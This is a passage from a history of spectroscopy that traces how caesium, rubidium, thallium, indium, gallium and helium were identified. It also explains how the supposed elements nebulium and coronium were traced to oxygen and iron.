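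With a few grams of each chloride, he could look for differences other than spectral ones. Besides the carbonate's behaviour in alcohol, he could point to crystal form, since rubidium nitrate crystallises differently from potassium nitrate (saltpetre), which it otherwise resembles. In electrical tests, an alloy of rubidium with mercury was more electropositive than potassium, which roughly means that it gives up electrons more easily, and caesium was more electropositive than either. These results provided the confirmation that the 1860 announcement had lacked. Other chemists could also look for the two metals. In *Analyse chimique fondée sur les observations du spectre*, the French chemist Louis Grandeau reported a search for both in natural waters, minerals and plants.

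Bunsen's atomic weight for rubidium, 85.36, was close to the modern 85.47, but his value for caesium, 123.35, was well below the modern 132.91. He corrected it to 132.99 in 1863. (The Royal Society of Chemistry gives his first caesium result as 128.4, but Hobiger and *Cæsium and Rubidium* both give about 123.4.)

The likeliest cause is rubidium left in the caesium, because rubidium atoms are lighter and pull the average down. If rubidium was responsible for the whole error, its share of the atoms was

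(132.9 − 123.35) / (132.9 − 85.5) ≈ 0.20

or about one atom in five. If the impurity was potassium, whose atoms are lighter still, one in ten would have been enough. Either way, a sample that looked nearly pure through the spectroscope was probably far from it. Rubidium's strongest lines lie where the eye is least sensitive, so a faint sign of them could mean a good deal of rubidium. The spectroscope had been excellent at revealing that caesium was there, and it was much worse at showing that nothing else was.

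### Rubidium's red lines

The 44 tonnes of water yielded more rubidium than caesium, but Kirchhoff and Bunsen noticed caesium first because its lines were much easier to see. Rubidium's two characteristic red lines lie beyond Fraunhofer's line A, at the extreme end of the visible spectrum, a region that *Cæsium and Rubidium* describes as visible only by unusual methods.

Kirchhoff and Bunsen found rubidium in lepidolite, a lithium-bearing mica, from Saxony. The Royal Society of Chemistry traces the discovery to spa water, perhaps because the water later yielded rubidium too, but Hobiger's summary of the 1861 paper explicitly names the mineral as the source. Kirchhoff and Bunsen dissolved the lepidolite and added platinum chloride. At first the precipitate showed only potassium's lines. After they boiled it with water a few times, two new lines appeared near the blue line of calcium, and after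 further boilings the two red lines appeared.

These lines grew stronger as the water carried the potassium away, so they had to belong to something that stayed in the precipitate. Faint lines of potassium should have weakened. Kirchhoff and Bunsen had found caesium's lines in what remained after they removed the known metals, but with rubidium they could watch the known lines weaken and the new ones strengthen during the same purification.

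Bunsen and Kirchhoff reported rubidium to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on 28 February 1861, about nine months after the academy heard about caesium. Later that year they named both metals with words from the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, who used *caesius* for the blue of a clear sky and *rubidus* for dark red. They obtained about two ounces of nearly pure rubidium salt from 150 kilograms of lepidolite.

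### From salts to metals

By the end of 1861, Bunsen had separated caesium and rubidium from everything else reasonably well, but as salts. He soon obtained metallic rubidium. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry, passing an electric current through molten rubidium chloride produced the metal, and so did strongly heating rubidium tartrate with carbon. Bunsen published on the metal's preparation and properties in 1863, so he isolated it within about two years of detecting it.

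Caesium metal took more than twenty years to isolate. When Bunsen passed a current through molten caesium chloride, he got a blue mass that he took for a new compound of caesium and chlorine. It was probably fine particles of the metal scattered through the chloride, so he may have made caesium without being able to collect it. He also deposited caesium into mercury from a solution in water, but he could not separate the two metals.

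Carl Setterberg, a Swedish doctoral student of August Kekulé in Bonn, solved the problem while working in Bunsen's laboratory in Heidelberg. Waste from the extraction of lithium from lepidolite gave him about 350 kilograms of mixed alums (double sulphates of aluminium and an alkali metal), which he crystallised repeatedly to obtain 10 kilograms of caesium alum. Bunsen had begun with seven grams of chloride. Setterberg therefore had enough material to try again when his first attempt, heating caesium tartrate with carbon, failed.

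Setterberg then tried cyanides, because another chemist had made potassium by passing a current through molten potassium cyanide. Caesium cyanide worked, but a mixture of four parts caesium cyanide to one part barium cyanide worked better because it melted more easily. Half an hour of current produced pellets of metal, which he kept under petroleum, away from air and water. He measured a melting point of 26 to 27 °C and a density of 1.88 grams per cubic centimetre, close to the modern values of 28.4 °C and 1.93.

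Hobiger dates the isolation of caesium metal to 1881, and others date it to 1882, when Setterberg published his description of the metal. That was 21 or 22 years after the first announcement, but chemists had confirmed from caesium's salts that the element existed within about a year. Isolating the metal took longer because caesium is unusually hard to separate from its compounds, and better spectral evidence would not have helped.

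Chemists have not always credited an element to whoever detected it. The Royal Society of Chemistry contrasts caesium with fluorine. Carl Scheele identified fluorine's acid in 1771, and by 1832 books gave an atomic weight for the element, but fluorine is usually credited to Henri Moissan, who isolated the gas in 1886. In the case of caesium, most textbooks leave out Setterberg, who isolated the metal.

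### The caesium that Plattner missed

In 1846, fourteen years before caesium's blue lines were discovered, the skilled chemist Carl Plattner of Freiberg analysed a rare mineral from Elba, now called pollucite. He missed the caesium in it and identified its alkali metals as potassium and sodium, but his percentages added up to only 92.75. In 1864 Félix Pisani, who knew about caesium, analysed the mineral again in Paris and found that it was about 34% caesium oxide.

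Plattner's mistake is easy to reconstruct. The usual test for potassium was to add platinum chloride and weigh the precipitate, and caesium forms the same kind of precipitate. A caesium atom weighs 3.4 times as much as a potassium atom, so a chemist who took the precipitate for potassium's would calculate far too little metal oxide from its weight. Potassium oxide accounts for 19.4% of the weight of the potassium salt, and caesium oxide for 41.8% of the caesium salt. Plattner's 16.51% of potassium oxide therefore corresponds to

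16.51 × (41.8 / 19.4) ≈ 35.6

per cent of caesium oxide, very near Pisani's result.

His figure for sodium was wrong for a related reason. Chemists commonly weighed all the alkali chlorides together, subtracted the potassium chloride and counted the rest as sodium chloride. If Plattner did the same, he subtracted too little and counted the difference as sodium chloride, and his weighings can be recalculated with caesium in place of potassium.

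| Constituent | Plattner's result (%) | Recalculated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Silica | 46.20 | 46.20 |
| Alumina | 16.39 | 16.39 |
| Iron oxide | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Potassium oxide | 16.51 | 0 |
| Caesium oxide | 0 | 35.6 |
| Sodium oxide | 10.47 | 1.8 |
| Water | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Total | 92.75 | 103.2 |

The new total is 3% too high instead of 7% too low, which is reasonable for a difficult analysis. Plattner's weighing had been good, and the missing 7% was a real sign that something was wrong. But an error in the silica or a loss during filtering could have caused the same shortfall, so it did not point to a new element.

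About a third of Plattner's sample was caesium, so he did not need a more sensitive test to detect it. A precipitate with platinum chloride is also a signature, and it had worked well for potassium when no other known metal that forms one was likely to be present. Rubidium and caesium form one too. *Cæsium and Rubidium* notes that neither ordinary reagents nor the blowpipe, which chemists used to heat small samples in a flame, could distinguish the new metals from potassium. A spectroscope could do so at a glance, because the three metals have lines in different places. It was also sensitive enough to help Kirchhoff and Bunsen find caesium in water where the metal was about two million times more dilute than in pollucite.

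### Thallium, indium and gallium

Roscoe remarked in lectures of 1868 that the spectroscope had led to four new elements in about seven years. The third was thallium. In March 1861 William Crookes in London was examining a selenium-bearing residue from a sulphuric acid works in the Harz mountains when he saw a brilliant green line that matched no known element. He announced a new element that was probably related to sulphur, but thallium is a heavy metal rather like lead. Unlike Kirchhoff and Bunsen, he had little chemical evidence about which family his element belonged to, and he could not work it out from the line alone. In 1862 Claude-Auguste Lamy found the same line in deposits from a sulphuric acid factory near Lille, which held enough thallium for him to make a small ingot. He made it little more than a year after Crookes first saw the line, and the two men quarrelled over the credit.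 Crookes later found thallium in ores from many countries, and the line was visible even when an ore contained only one part in 100,000.

Ferdinand Reich and Theodor Richter discovered indium in 1863 while testing local zinc ores for thallium's green line at the mining academy in Freiberg. Reich was colour-blind, so Richter used the spectroscope. He saw no green line but did see a bright indigo one at 451 nanometres. Caesium's stronger line is only about four nanometres away, so they depended on a catalogue that now included caesium and on an instrument that could distinguish the two lines. They had small amounts of the metal within about a year, and by 1867 there was enough to show a half-kilogram ingot at the Paris world's fair.

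Gallium went from spectral lines to metal the fastest. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran saw two violet lines in August 1875 in material from a zinc ore mined at Pierrefitte in the Pyrenees, and before the end of the year he had used an electric current to obtain a little of the metal. The periodic table provided separate evidence for the element. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev had predicted it from a gap below aluminium, with an atomic weight of about 68 (the actual value is 69.7) and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. He also expected someone to find it with a spectroscope. Lecoq de Boisbaudran was not looking for Mendeleev's element and apparently did not know about the prediction. When Lecoq de Boisbaudran first measured gallium's density, he got 4.7, and Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq de Boisbaudran purified the metal, measured it again and got 5.9.

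## 1868 to 1895: helium, found in sunlight before it was found on Earth

The chemists who found thallium, indium and gallium each had a residue or an ore they could purify. Helium's line was found in light from the edge of the Sun, and for 27 years nobody knowingly had any of the substance that produced it.

Papers and letters from the time contradict much of the usual story of helium's discovery, which Physics Today's *Helium discovered* (2016) gives. In that story, Jules Janssen saw a bright yellow line during the total eclipse of 18 August 1868. Norman Lockyer found it again two months later and concluded that it came from an element unknown on Earth, which he and the chemist Edward Frankland named helium. But Janssen apparently thought the line was sodium's, Lockyer at first thought it probably came from hydrogen, and Frankland did not believe in the new element.

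### A yellow line near sodium's

Astronomers went to India for the eclipse partly to learn the nature of prominences, the red flames that appear around the Sun's edge when the Moon covers its disc. Janssen, at Guntur, saw that their spectrum consisted of bright lines, so they had to be glowing gas. According to Marshall and Marshall (2012), in *Rediscovery of the Elements*, he recognised hydrogen's red and blue lines, which fall at Fraunhofer's C and F, and assumed that a yellow line was sodium's D. The Linda Hall Library notes that his paper left the yellow line out. But Norman Pogson, observing from Masulipatam, sketched the spectrum and noted that the yellow line did not coincide with the D lines, according to Rao (2014) in *Charles Michie Smith*.

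The mistake was easy to make. During a total eclipse, the Moon blocks the ordinary sunlight in which the dark D lines would appear, so Janssen could not compare the yellow line with them, and he had only a few minutes to observe it.

Lockyer worked from his home in London without an eclipse. The glare of the sky normally hides prominences, but it contains every colour, so additional prisms spread it out and dim it, while the light of a single line stays in one place and remains bright. Lockyer's new spectroscope, with seven prisms, arrived on 16 October 1868, and four days later he found a prominence. The day after the eclipse, Janssen had worked out his own way of seeing prominences in daylight. The French Academy of Sciences heard both reports on 26 October, and the two men agreed to share the credit for the method. Writers have since extended that shared credit to helium. Singh, Ramesh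 and Priyal (2026), in *Coronal spectroscopy*, still trace the discovery to Janssen's observation of the yellow line.

Lockyer, in *Spectroscopic Observations of the Sun.--No. II*, describes exclaiming "at last!" when a bright red line appeared at C and then fetching his wife to confirm it. Cole, in *150 years since the discovery of Helium*, mistakenly links the exclamation to the yellow line, which Lockyer found later that day while searching from C towards D. The yellow line was single, less vivid than the red one, and a little beyond the sodium pair.

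Modern measurements put the sodium lines, D1 and D2, at 589.592 and 588.995 nanometres and the new line, which Lockyer named D3, at 587.562. D3 is 1.43 nanometres from D2, almost the same as the gap between caesium's fainter blue line and strontium's. This is more than twice the distance between D1 and D2, which Lockyer's instrument separated widely, so he could hardly have confused D3 with either.

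Motion could not plausibly account for the gap. The lines of a gas shift towards the blue when the gas approaches the observer, but to move D2 to the position of D3, sodium would have to approach at

(1.433 / 588.995) × 299,792 km/s ≈ 730 km/s

It would have to do so wherever Lockyer looked along the Sun's edge, and it would show two shifted lines instead of one.

Lockyer also found no dark line in ordinary sunlight at the position of D3. He measured the position three times with a micrometer in November, and it fell between two lines of "almost inconceivable faintness" on the most detailed map he could consult. Kirchhoff's method of identifying iron in the Sun could not identify the source of D3, because there was no dark line to match and no known substance to match it with.

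### Hydrogen or a new element

In his 1868 paper, Lockyer wrote that the yellow line "most probably" came from the same substance as the lines at C and F, which Janssen had already identified as hydrogen's. When he placed the slit of his spectroscope across the Sun's edge, the length of each line showed how far the gas extended above the surface. The yellow line was as long as the other two. Lockyer also knew that the physicists Julius Plücker and Johann Wilhelm Hittorf had greatly changed hydrogen's spectrum by changing the gas's temperature and pressure. In some of their tubes, extra lines had appeared near those of sodium.

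This was a sensible first guess, but two gases mixed together would also give lines of equal length. Every prominence Lockyer examined contained hydrogen, so he could not check whether the yellow line appeared without it. He remained unsure, and in a table published in 1869 he labelled the line "Hydrogen" with a question mark.

Lockyer and Frankland then studied hydrogen in the laboratory but could not make it produce the D3 line. Frankland suggested trying extremely long tubes of hydrogen, presumably because light too faint to notice in a short tube might add up in a long one. Apparently nobody built them. Lockyer came to believe the line belonged to a new element, which he privately called helium, after the Greek word for the Sun. He admitted he did not know whether it was a metal or a gas.

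The name first reached the public in August 1871, when William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, mentioned helium in his presidential address to the British Association and credited it to both Frankland and Lockyer. According to Marshall and Marshall, however, Frankland did not want his name linked to what he considered an imaginary element. In a letter of September 1872 he made clear that he did not support the idea, and he expected someone to get the line from hydrogen under more extreme conditions. William Ramsay, who later found helium on Earth, recalled differently in the Nobel Prize's *Sir William Ramsay* that Frankland and Lockyer had both concluded that the element was new. Neither Frankland nor Lockyer formally published a claim to it before the 1890s.

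### Twenty-seven years without a sample

Kirchhoff and Bunsen had tested their salts by varying the conditions and purifying the sample, but astronomers could not do this with the gas around the Sun. They could wait for a prominence to become brighter or more violent, but they could not remove the hydrogen and see whether the D3 line remained.

They also could not use an argument like Kirchhoff's calculation for iron, which needed dozens of matching lines, because the case for helium rested mainly on one. The American astronomer Charles Young associated two fainter lines with that line, but without a sample he could not check whether all three came from one substance.

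By 1888 astronomers had reported D3 in the Orion nebula, but this did little to show whether hydrogen produced the line, because the nebula also contains plenty of hydrogen. Failed attempts to get the line from hydrogen counted against Frankland's explanation, but only at the temperatures and pressures that a laboratory could reach.

Opinion was therefore divided over whether helium was real. John William Draper, the first president of the American Chemical Society, spoke of it as a real element in 1876. The Belgian astronomer Eugène Spée rejected it in 1880. The German spectroscopist Heinrich Kayser gave it the symbol He in an 1883 textbook, though his own note on helium and argon dates from 1895. Most researchers did not address the question. Alfred Tuckerman's 1888 bibliography of spectroscopy listed one paper on helium, compared with 48 in the supplement covering the years to 1900.

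The sceptics had good reasons. Chemists had already announced several elements on spectral evidence that nobody could confirm. A green line that astronomers found in the Sun's corona in 1869 turned out to come from iron under extreme conditions, the kind of explanation Frankland preferred for D3.

Luigi Palmieri claimed in 1881 to have seen D3, helium's yellow line, in material from Vesuvius. The claim is doubtful, although Physics Today counts it as the first detection of helium on Earth. A helium atom needs about ten times as much energy as a sodium atom to emit its yellow line, far more than a gas flame supplies. If Palmieri heated his material in a flame, as chemists usually did, he must have seen something else.

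### Hillebrand's nitrogen

William Hillebrand, a chemist at the US Geological Survey who had studied under Bunsen and Kirchhoff, collected helium several years before Ramsay did. Clarke, his former chief, tells the story and prints the letters in *William Francis Hillebrand* (1925). In 1887 Clarke obtained an unusually pure crystal of uraninite, a uranium ore, from a quarry in Connecticut. When Hillebrand dissolved some of the powdered crystal in sulphuric acid, gas bubbled off slowly until all the powder had dissolved. Carbon dioxide, the gas a chemist would usually suspect, would have come off quickly at the start.

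Hillebrand and a colleague, William Hallock, sealed some of the gas in a glass tube, passed a current through it and saw a brilliant nitrogen spectrum. They also used sparks to turn some of the gas into ammonia by adding hydrogen, and into nitric acid by adding oxygen. Nitrogen was the only known gas that did all of this, so in 1890 Hillebrand published his conclusion that the gas was nitrogen.

In a letter to Ramsay in April 1895, Hillebrand listed the signs that there had been something else in the gas. The ammonia had formed very slowly, and even after several days of sparking only a little of the gas had reacted. He and Hallock had also seen bright lines that matched nothing on their maps. One of the two men had suggested, not quite seriously, that they had found a new element. But the lines varied from sample to sample, Hillebrand was new to this kind of spectroscopy, and he knew that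 a gas could change its spectrum with the current and the pressure. He left the lines out of his paper and later regretted it.

His weighings also contained a clue. Plattner's analysis of pollucite had added up to too little; several of Hillebrand's analyses of uraninite added up to too much. Hillebrand realised in 1895 that a gas about half as dense as nitrogen would explain the excess. On a scale where hydrogen is 1, nitrogen has a density of 14 and helium 2, so a mixture with a density of 7 would contain

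(7 − 2) / (14 − 2) ≈ 0.42

or about 42% nitrogen by volume, with helium making up the rest. Ramsay later examined gas from Hillebrand's own mineral and found at least 10% nitrogen in it, which is compatible with this rough figure.

Hillebrand had therefore identified nitrogen correctly, but he mistakenly treated good evidence that nitrogen was present as evidence that little else was present. He could have tested this by running the sparks until no more gas reacted, because helium would have remained.

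### Ramsay's cleveite

Ramsay and Lord Rayleigh had recently discovered argon, an unreactive gas in air, and Ramsay wanted to find a mineral that contained it in chemical combination. He was not looking for Lockyer's element either, but it seemed that Hillebrand's unreactive "nitrogen" might be argon. Ramsay bought some cleveite, a Norwegian variety of uraninite, from a London dealer, dissolved it in weak acid and examined the gas it released.

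On 25 March 1895, Ramsay wrote to Clarke that he had seen most of argon's lines, some unfamiliar ones, and a yellow one of "astonishing brilliancy". The yellow line was close to sodium's pair but did not coincide with it, and William Crookes, the discoverer of thallium, measured its position. Ramsay had at first called the new gas krypton in his notebook.

| Line | Crookes, 1895 (nm) | Modern value (nm) | Difference (nm) |
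|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium D1 | 589.51 | 589.592 | 0.082 |
| Sodium D2 | 588.91 | 588.995 | 0.085 |
| Yellow line of the gas | 587.45 | 587.562 | 0.112 |

All three 1895 values are about a tenth of a nanometre too low, so most of the error came from the scale and cancels when the lines are compared with one another. In the 1895 figures, the gas's line is 1.46 nanometres from D2, only 0.03 more than the modern gap between D3 and D2. A line placed at random between 400 and 700 nanometres would fall within 0.03 nanometres of D3 about once in 5,000 times. The gas had a fair number of lines, which makes a chance match more likely, but the matching line was its brightest, and D3 was the most conspicuous unexplained line in prominences.

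Ramsay could also do what no astronomer could, and remove the hydrogen. In April he gave Hillebrand a density of 1.55 for the original gas and 3.6 for what was left without hydrogen, again taking hydrogen as 1. The share of hydrogen was therefore

(3.6 − 1.55) / (3.6 − 1) ≈ 0.79

or nearly four-fifths. If D3 had belonged to hydrogen under some unusual condition, it should have faded as Ramsay took the hydrogen away. Instead, helium's lines were inconspicuous until he had absorbed most of the hydrogen in palladium and then exploded and sparked the remainder with oxygen. After that they became very marked. The evidence for rubidium had been of the same kind.

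Lockyer wanted to see the line himself, but the first sample he received from Ramsay was unusable, according to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), so he extracted the gas himself and confirmed the result. The tube may have worn out, since Ramsay warned Hillebrand that the helium spectrum disappeared after five or six hours of continuous current. Ramsay was still cautious in the title of his preliminary note to the Royal Society, *On a Gas Showing the Spectrum of Helium*, where he went on to call helium the "reputed cause of D3".

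In Uppsala, Per Teodor Cleve and his student Nils Abraham Langlet independently obtained helium from cleveite within weeks of Ramsay, and their sample was purer than his. Air had leaked into Ramsay's apparatus, and its argon remained after he removed the nitrogen and oxygen. He did not suspect a leak because he had hoped to find argon. In May he was still wondering whether argon and helium shared a constituent, because some of their spectral lines seemed to coincide. Cleve saw no argon lines. He reported a density of 2.02, close to the modern 1.99, while Ramsay's values were 3.9 for gas from cleveite and 2.2 for gas from a related mineral.

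Nobody in 1895 knew why uranium ores contained helium. Ramsay and Frederick Soddy found the reason in 1903, when they saw helium's D3 line in the spectrum of gas given off by radium. Radioactive decay produces helium, and some of it stays trapped in the ore.

### Single or double

In the summer of 1895, Carl Runge and Friedrich Paschen, working in Hanover, found that the yellow line of the gas from cleveite was double, with a faint companion about 0.035 nanometres from the main line. This cast doubt on the identification, because observers of the Sun had always described D3 as single. If the solar line really was single, the gas on Earth was something else, so Runge headed his letter to Nature "Terrestrial Helium (?)".

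The companion was easy to miss because it lies about seventeen times closer to the main line than the two sodium lines lie to each other. Crookes still listed a single line in the detailed spectrum he published that August. The astronomers George Ellery Hale in the United States and William Huggins in London looked for a companion in the Sun's spectrum, and both reported that solar D3 was double too, with its faint component on the same side. The match between Sun and laboratory now covered two lines, their spacing and which was brighter, and it had passed a test that could have ruled it out.

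Runge and Paschen also sorted the gas's lines into two families, each with its own regular spacing, and concluded that the gas was a mixture of two elements. Lockyer agreed and named the second one asterium. This time chemists had a sample and could try to separate the two. August Hagenbach tried in 1896 by diffusion, which separates gases because lighter ones pass through small openings faster. Neither he nor anyone else ever obtained one family of lines without the other, because both belong to helium. Lockyer still counted asterium as a separate element in 1900.

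## 1864 to 1943: lines wrongly assigned to new elements, and the theory that explained them

Chemists could test the claim for asterium because they had the gas in a tube. The evidence for two other supposed elements, nebulium and coronium, came entirely from light in the sky, and astronomers took more than sixty years to find out that neither exists. The green lines attributed to nebulium come from oxygen, and the green line attributed to coronium comes from iron.

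### Green lines in a nebula

In August 1864 the English astronomer William Huggins pointed a spectroscope at a nebula in the constellation Draco, now called the Cat's Eye. It is a planetary nebula, a class that looks like small discs in a telescope. Nobody knew whether these discs were gas or clusters of stars too distant to separate. In Huggins and Miller's *On the Spectra of Some of the Nebulae* (1864), Huggins recalls seeing a short line of light instead of the spectrum he expected, and suspecting a fault in the instrument. A narrower slit showed three separate lines. Only glowing gas was known to give isolated bright lines, so he correctly concluded that the nebula was not a cluster of stars. He found the brightest of the three lines in seven other nebulae.

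Identifying the gas was harder. Huggins compared the nebula's lines side by side with those of an electric spark in air. The faintest matched a line of hydrogen, and the brightest matched the brightest line of nitrogen. The middle one lay close to a barium line but did not coincide with it. His positions were good. He put the faintest line about three times as far from the brightest as the middle one was, and modern wavelengths of 500.7, 495.9 and 486.1 nanometres give

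(500.7 − 486.1) / (500.7 − 495.9) ≈ 3.0

The match with nitrogen still troubled him. None of the thirty or so other elements he had measured had a strong line so close, but nitrogen also has two strong double lines, and at least one of them should have been easy to see in the nebula. He built an apparatus to test whether hydrogen could suppress them, and he continued to treat their absence as a problem. He suggested that the nebula might contain "a form of matter more elementary than nitrogen".

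The match was an accident, and astronomers dropped the nitrogen explanation as their measurements improved. By about 1900 most of them attributed the green lines to a new element. Kulkarni (2024), in *On the strengths of nebular lines*, suggests that the discovery of helium in the Sun may have inspired this view. The history *Cat's Eye Nebula* credits the name nebulium to W. H. Wright in 1918, but the British physicist John Nicholson was already using it in 1911. Wright catalogued the lines of many nebulae but could identify fewer than half of the lines.

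### A green line in the corona

During the total solar eclipse over North America on 7 August 1869, Charles Young and William Harkness each saw a faint green line in the spectrum of the corona, the pale halo around the Sun. According to the history *Solar Corona*, Young placed the line at 1474 on the scale of Kirchhoff's solar map, where iron has a line. But iron has hundreds of lines, and it seemed odd that only one should appear, and so high above the Sun. Young came to doubt that the line came from iron, though he still thought its source must be related to iron somehow.

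These objections were reasonable, but he had the position wrong. Measurements at the eclipse of 1898 put the green line at 530.3 nanometres, about 1.4 nanometres from the iron line at 531.7. Lockyer had easily separated D3, helium's yellow line, from the nearer of sodium's two lines, which is almost the same distance away, but he could observe prominences on any clear day. Astronomers could study the green line only during the few minutes of a total eclipse until Bernard Lyot observed it without one in 1930.

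With iron apparently ruled out, coronium seemed even more likely to be a new element. Dmitri Mendeleev included it among the very light elements he proposed in 1903, according to Oxford University Press' *How false discoveries in chemistry led to progress in science*. There was a similar candidate in the Earth's atmosphere. Anders Ångström had found a green line in the aurora, near 557.7 nanometres, and around 1912 Alfred Wegener suggested calling its source geocoronium. The source was later found to be oxygen, according to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket*.

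### From Balmer's formula to Bohr's atom

Nobody in 1869 could calculate where any element's lines ought to fall. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that fitted the visible lines of hydrogen. In modern notation it is

1/λ = R × (1/2² − 1/n²)

where λ is the wavelength, R is a constant, and n is 3 for the first line, 4 for the second and so on. The formula described the lines very accurately but gave no reason for them.

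Niels Bohr supplied one in 1913. He proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, which he numbered 1, 2, 3 and upwards. The atom emits light when its electron drops from a higher level to a lower one, and the frequency of the light equals the energy lost divided by Planck's constant, h. Baily (2012), in *Early Atomic Models*, follows the derivation, which gives the frequency as

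ν = (2π²me⁴ / h³) × (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

where m and e are the electron's mass and charge, and n₁ and n₂ are the lower and upper levels.

Hydrogen's red line, which had helped Janssen identify the gas in prominences, comes from a drop from level 3 to level 2. The bracket is 1/4 − 1/9 = 5/36, or 0.139. Bohr's values for the constants make the first factor about 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, so the frequency is 4.3 × 10¹⁴ per second. Dividing the speed of light by this gives a wavelength of 696 nanometres, 6% above the measured 656. Most of the error came from the constants, which physicists had not yet measured well. Modern values give 656.

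Bohr did have some freedom in building the theory. One step includes a factor of one half, and Baily remarks that its main justification was that the results agreed with experiment. But the same formula also covered other atoms. Edward Pickering had found lines in starlight that resembled hydrogen's, and in 1912 Alfred Fowler produced them in a tube of hydrogen that also contained some helium. Like Pickering, he credited them to hydrogen. Bohr's theory assigned them to ionised helium, meaning helium atoms that have lost an electron. With one electron left, such an atom behaves like hydrogen with twice the charge in its nucleus, and this multiplies every frequency by four. A drop from level 6 to level 4 then gives

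4 × (1/4² − 1/6²) = 5/36

which is the same as for hydrogen's red line, apart from a tiny correction for the heavier nucleus. A drop from level 7 to level 4 gives a line between two of hydrogen's. Friedrich Paschen later confirmed the identification by getting the lines from helium without any hydrogen.

When an atom loses an electron, the nucleus holds the remaining ones more tightly, and all their energies change. The positions of the atom's lines therefore depend on how many electrons it has left as well as on the charge of its nucleus. In 1860 Kirchhoff and Bunsen changed the salt and the fuel without moving any lines, but their flames were too cool to remove many electrons. Even in their hottest flame, an atom has a kinetic energy of a few tenths of an electronvolt. Removing two electrons from an oxygen atom takes about 49 electronvolts, and removing just the thirteenth electron from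 an iron atom takes about 355.

Theory could also mislead. Before Bohr, Nicholson tried to explain the coronal lines with protofluorine, a hypothetical element with five electrons circling a nucleus. Protofluorine does not exist, but *Constitution and model* (2014) notes that Bohr acknowledged the excellent agreement between Nicholson's calculations and the observed lines. Bohr's theory also shared Nicholson's suggestion that an electron's angular momentum changes in fixed steps.

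Part of the agreement came from generous rounding. For a coronal line at 398.7 nanometres, Nicholson calculated a ratio of energy to frequency of 154.94 × 10⁻²⁷, which he took to be exactly 25 times Planck's constant, allowing for small errors in the electron's charge and mass. With the value of the constant that Bohr used in 1913, it is

154.94 / 6.55 ≈ 23.7

Better measurements of the coronal lines made Nicholson's fit worse, and he soon found that the green line, the strongest, did not belong to protofluorine. His model also could not produce hydrogen's Balmer lines, as *Textbook myths about early atomic models* (2022) points out. Unlike Bohr, who started from a real element and derived lines that others could check with a sample, Nicholson had invented an element to fit a set of lines.

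### Moseley's count of the elements

In 1913 Henry Moseley, working in Manchester, measured the X-rays that metals give off when fast electrons strike them. These X-rays come from an atom's innermost electrons, so chemical bonds and missing outer electrons hardly affect them. For the strongest line, his law amounts to

energy ≈ 10.2 × (Z − 1)² electronvolts

where Z is the atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus. The 10.2 is the energy of a drop from level 2 to level 1 in Bohr's hydrogen atom. Iron, with 26 protons, should give 10.2 × 25² = 6,375 electronvolts, and cobalt, with 27, should give 6,895. The measured values are about 6,400 and 6,930.

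Because Z has to be a whole number, no element can lie between iron and cobalt. A gap in the X-ray series also shows how many elements are missing. Mendeleev had predicted gallium from a gap in chemical properties, but he could not use those properties to count the rare earths, because these metals are so alike. *Chemists and physicists behaving badly* (Fontani, Orna and Costa, 2020) lists places 43, 61, 72, 75, 85 and 87 as still vacant in the early 1920s.

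All six belonged to fairly heavy elements, so none could be nebulium's, whose atomic weight Nicholson had calculated in 1918 as 1.31, between hydrogen and helium. The American astronomer Henry Norris Russell concluded in the mid-1920s that nebulium's lines had to come from "atoms of known kinds shining under unfamiliar conditions".

Knowing about a gap in the periodic table also tempted people to fill it. In 1924 Luigi Rolla's group in Florence believed it had photographed the X-ray spectrum of element 61. Rolla deposited the result with an academy in a sealed envelope and revealed it after a group in Illinois announced the same element in 1926. The Florence group carried out 56,142 crystallisations in search of the element, which it called florentium. Rolla took an enriched sample to Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, where an examination found no element 61. The element has no stable isotope,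 and minerals contain far too little of it for either group to have detected. An X-ray spectrum is excellent evidence of an element's identity, but someone has to judge whether a faint mark on a photographic plate is a line, and both groups were hoping to see one at a position they already knew.

### Nebulium's lines come from oxygen

Ira Bowen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, read Russell's remark and thought of atoms stuck in what physicists call metastable levels. An electron normally drops to a lower level within about a hundred-millionth of a second. From a metastable level the usual kind of drop is impossible, and the electron has to wait for a much slower process. Physicists call the resulting lines forbidden, although they are only very improbable. For the upper level of nebulium's green pair, the two possible drops have rates of 0.018 and 0.0062 per second,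 so the average wait is

1 / (0.018 + 0.0062) ≈ 41 seconds

In 1927 Bowen calculated the wavelengths that such drops would give. Laboratory measurements of ultraviolet lines had already fixed the energies of the levels, so he did not need to adjust anything to fit the nebulae. The green pair matched oxygen that had lost two electrons, and other unexplained lines matched oxygen and nitrogen that had each lost one. Several lines now agreed with independently measured energies, whereas Huggins had matched only one line to nitrogen.

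*Cat's Eye Nebula* gives the density of nebulae as between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻²⁰ grams per cubic centimetre. At these densities, an atom goes from ten seconds to a few hours between collisions. Bowen noted that the interval was never more than a thousandth of a second in the thinnest laboratory gas, and argued that collisions there would remove nearly all the energy before the atom could emit the forbidden light.

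Kulkarni shows that this explanation is incomplete. A denser gas also has more collisions that lift atoms into the metastable level in the first place. These two effects balance, so the forbidden light from each atom rises to a ceiling and stays there. Ordinary lines have a far higher ceiling. In simplified units, the light from each atom is

brightness = A × n / (A + n)

where A is the rate of the drop and n is the density of the particles that collide with the atom. Suppose that a forbidden line has an A of 1 and an ordinary line has an A of 100. At a density of 0.1 their brightnesses are 0.091 and 0.100, nearly equal. At a density of 10,000 they are 1 and 99. In reality the rates differ by a factor of billions, so in a laboratory tube the ordinary lines overwhelm the forbidden ones. Kulkarni adds that most ordinary lines of these atoms lie in the ultraviolet, where early astronomers could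 not see them, and this made the green pair look even more isolated.

Experimenters had therefore produced the right kind of oxygen in their sparks long before 1927, but never in a thin enough gas. In 1931 a laboratory finally recorded two red forbidden lines of oxygen, using a two-hour exposure of a tube at a pressure below 0.003 atmospheres.

### Coronium's lines come from iron

Bowen's success encouraged others to look for coronium among the known elements, and they repeatedly thought they had found it. In 1928 I. M. Freeman matched more than half of the coronal lines to argon. Russell and Bowen checked this and found only slightly more matches than chance would give with such wide margins of error. The best-measured coronal lines, which should have agreed most closely, differed from the argon lines by more than the uncertainty in their positions.

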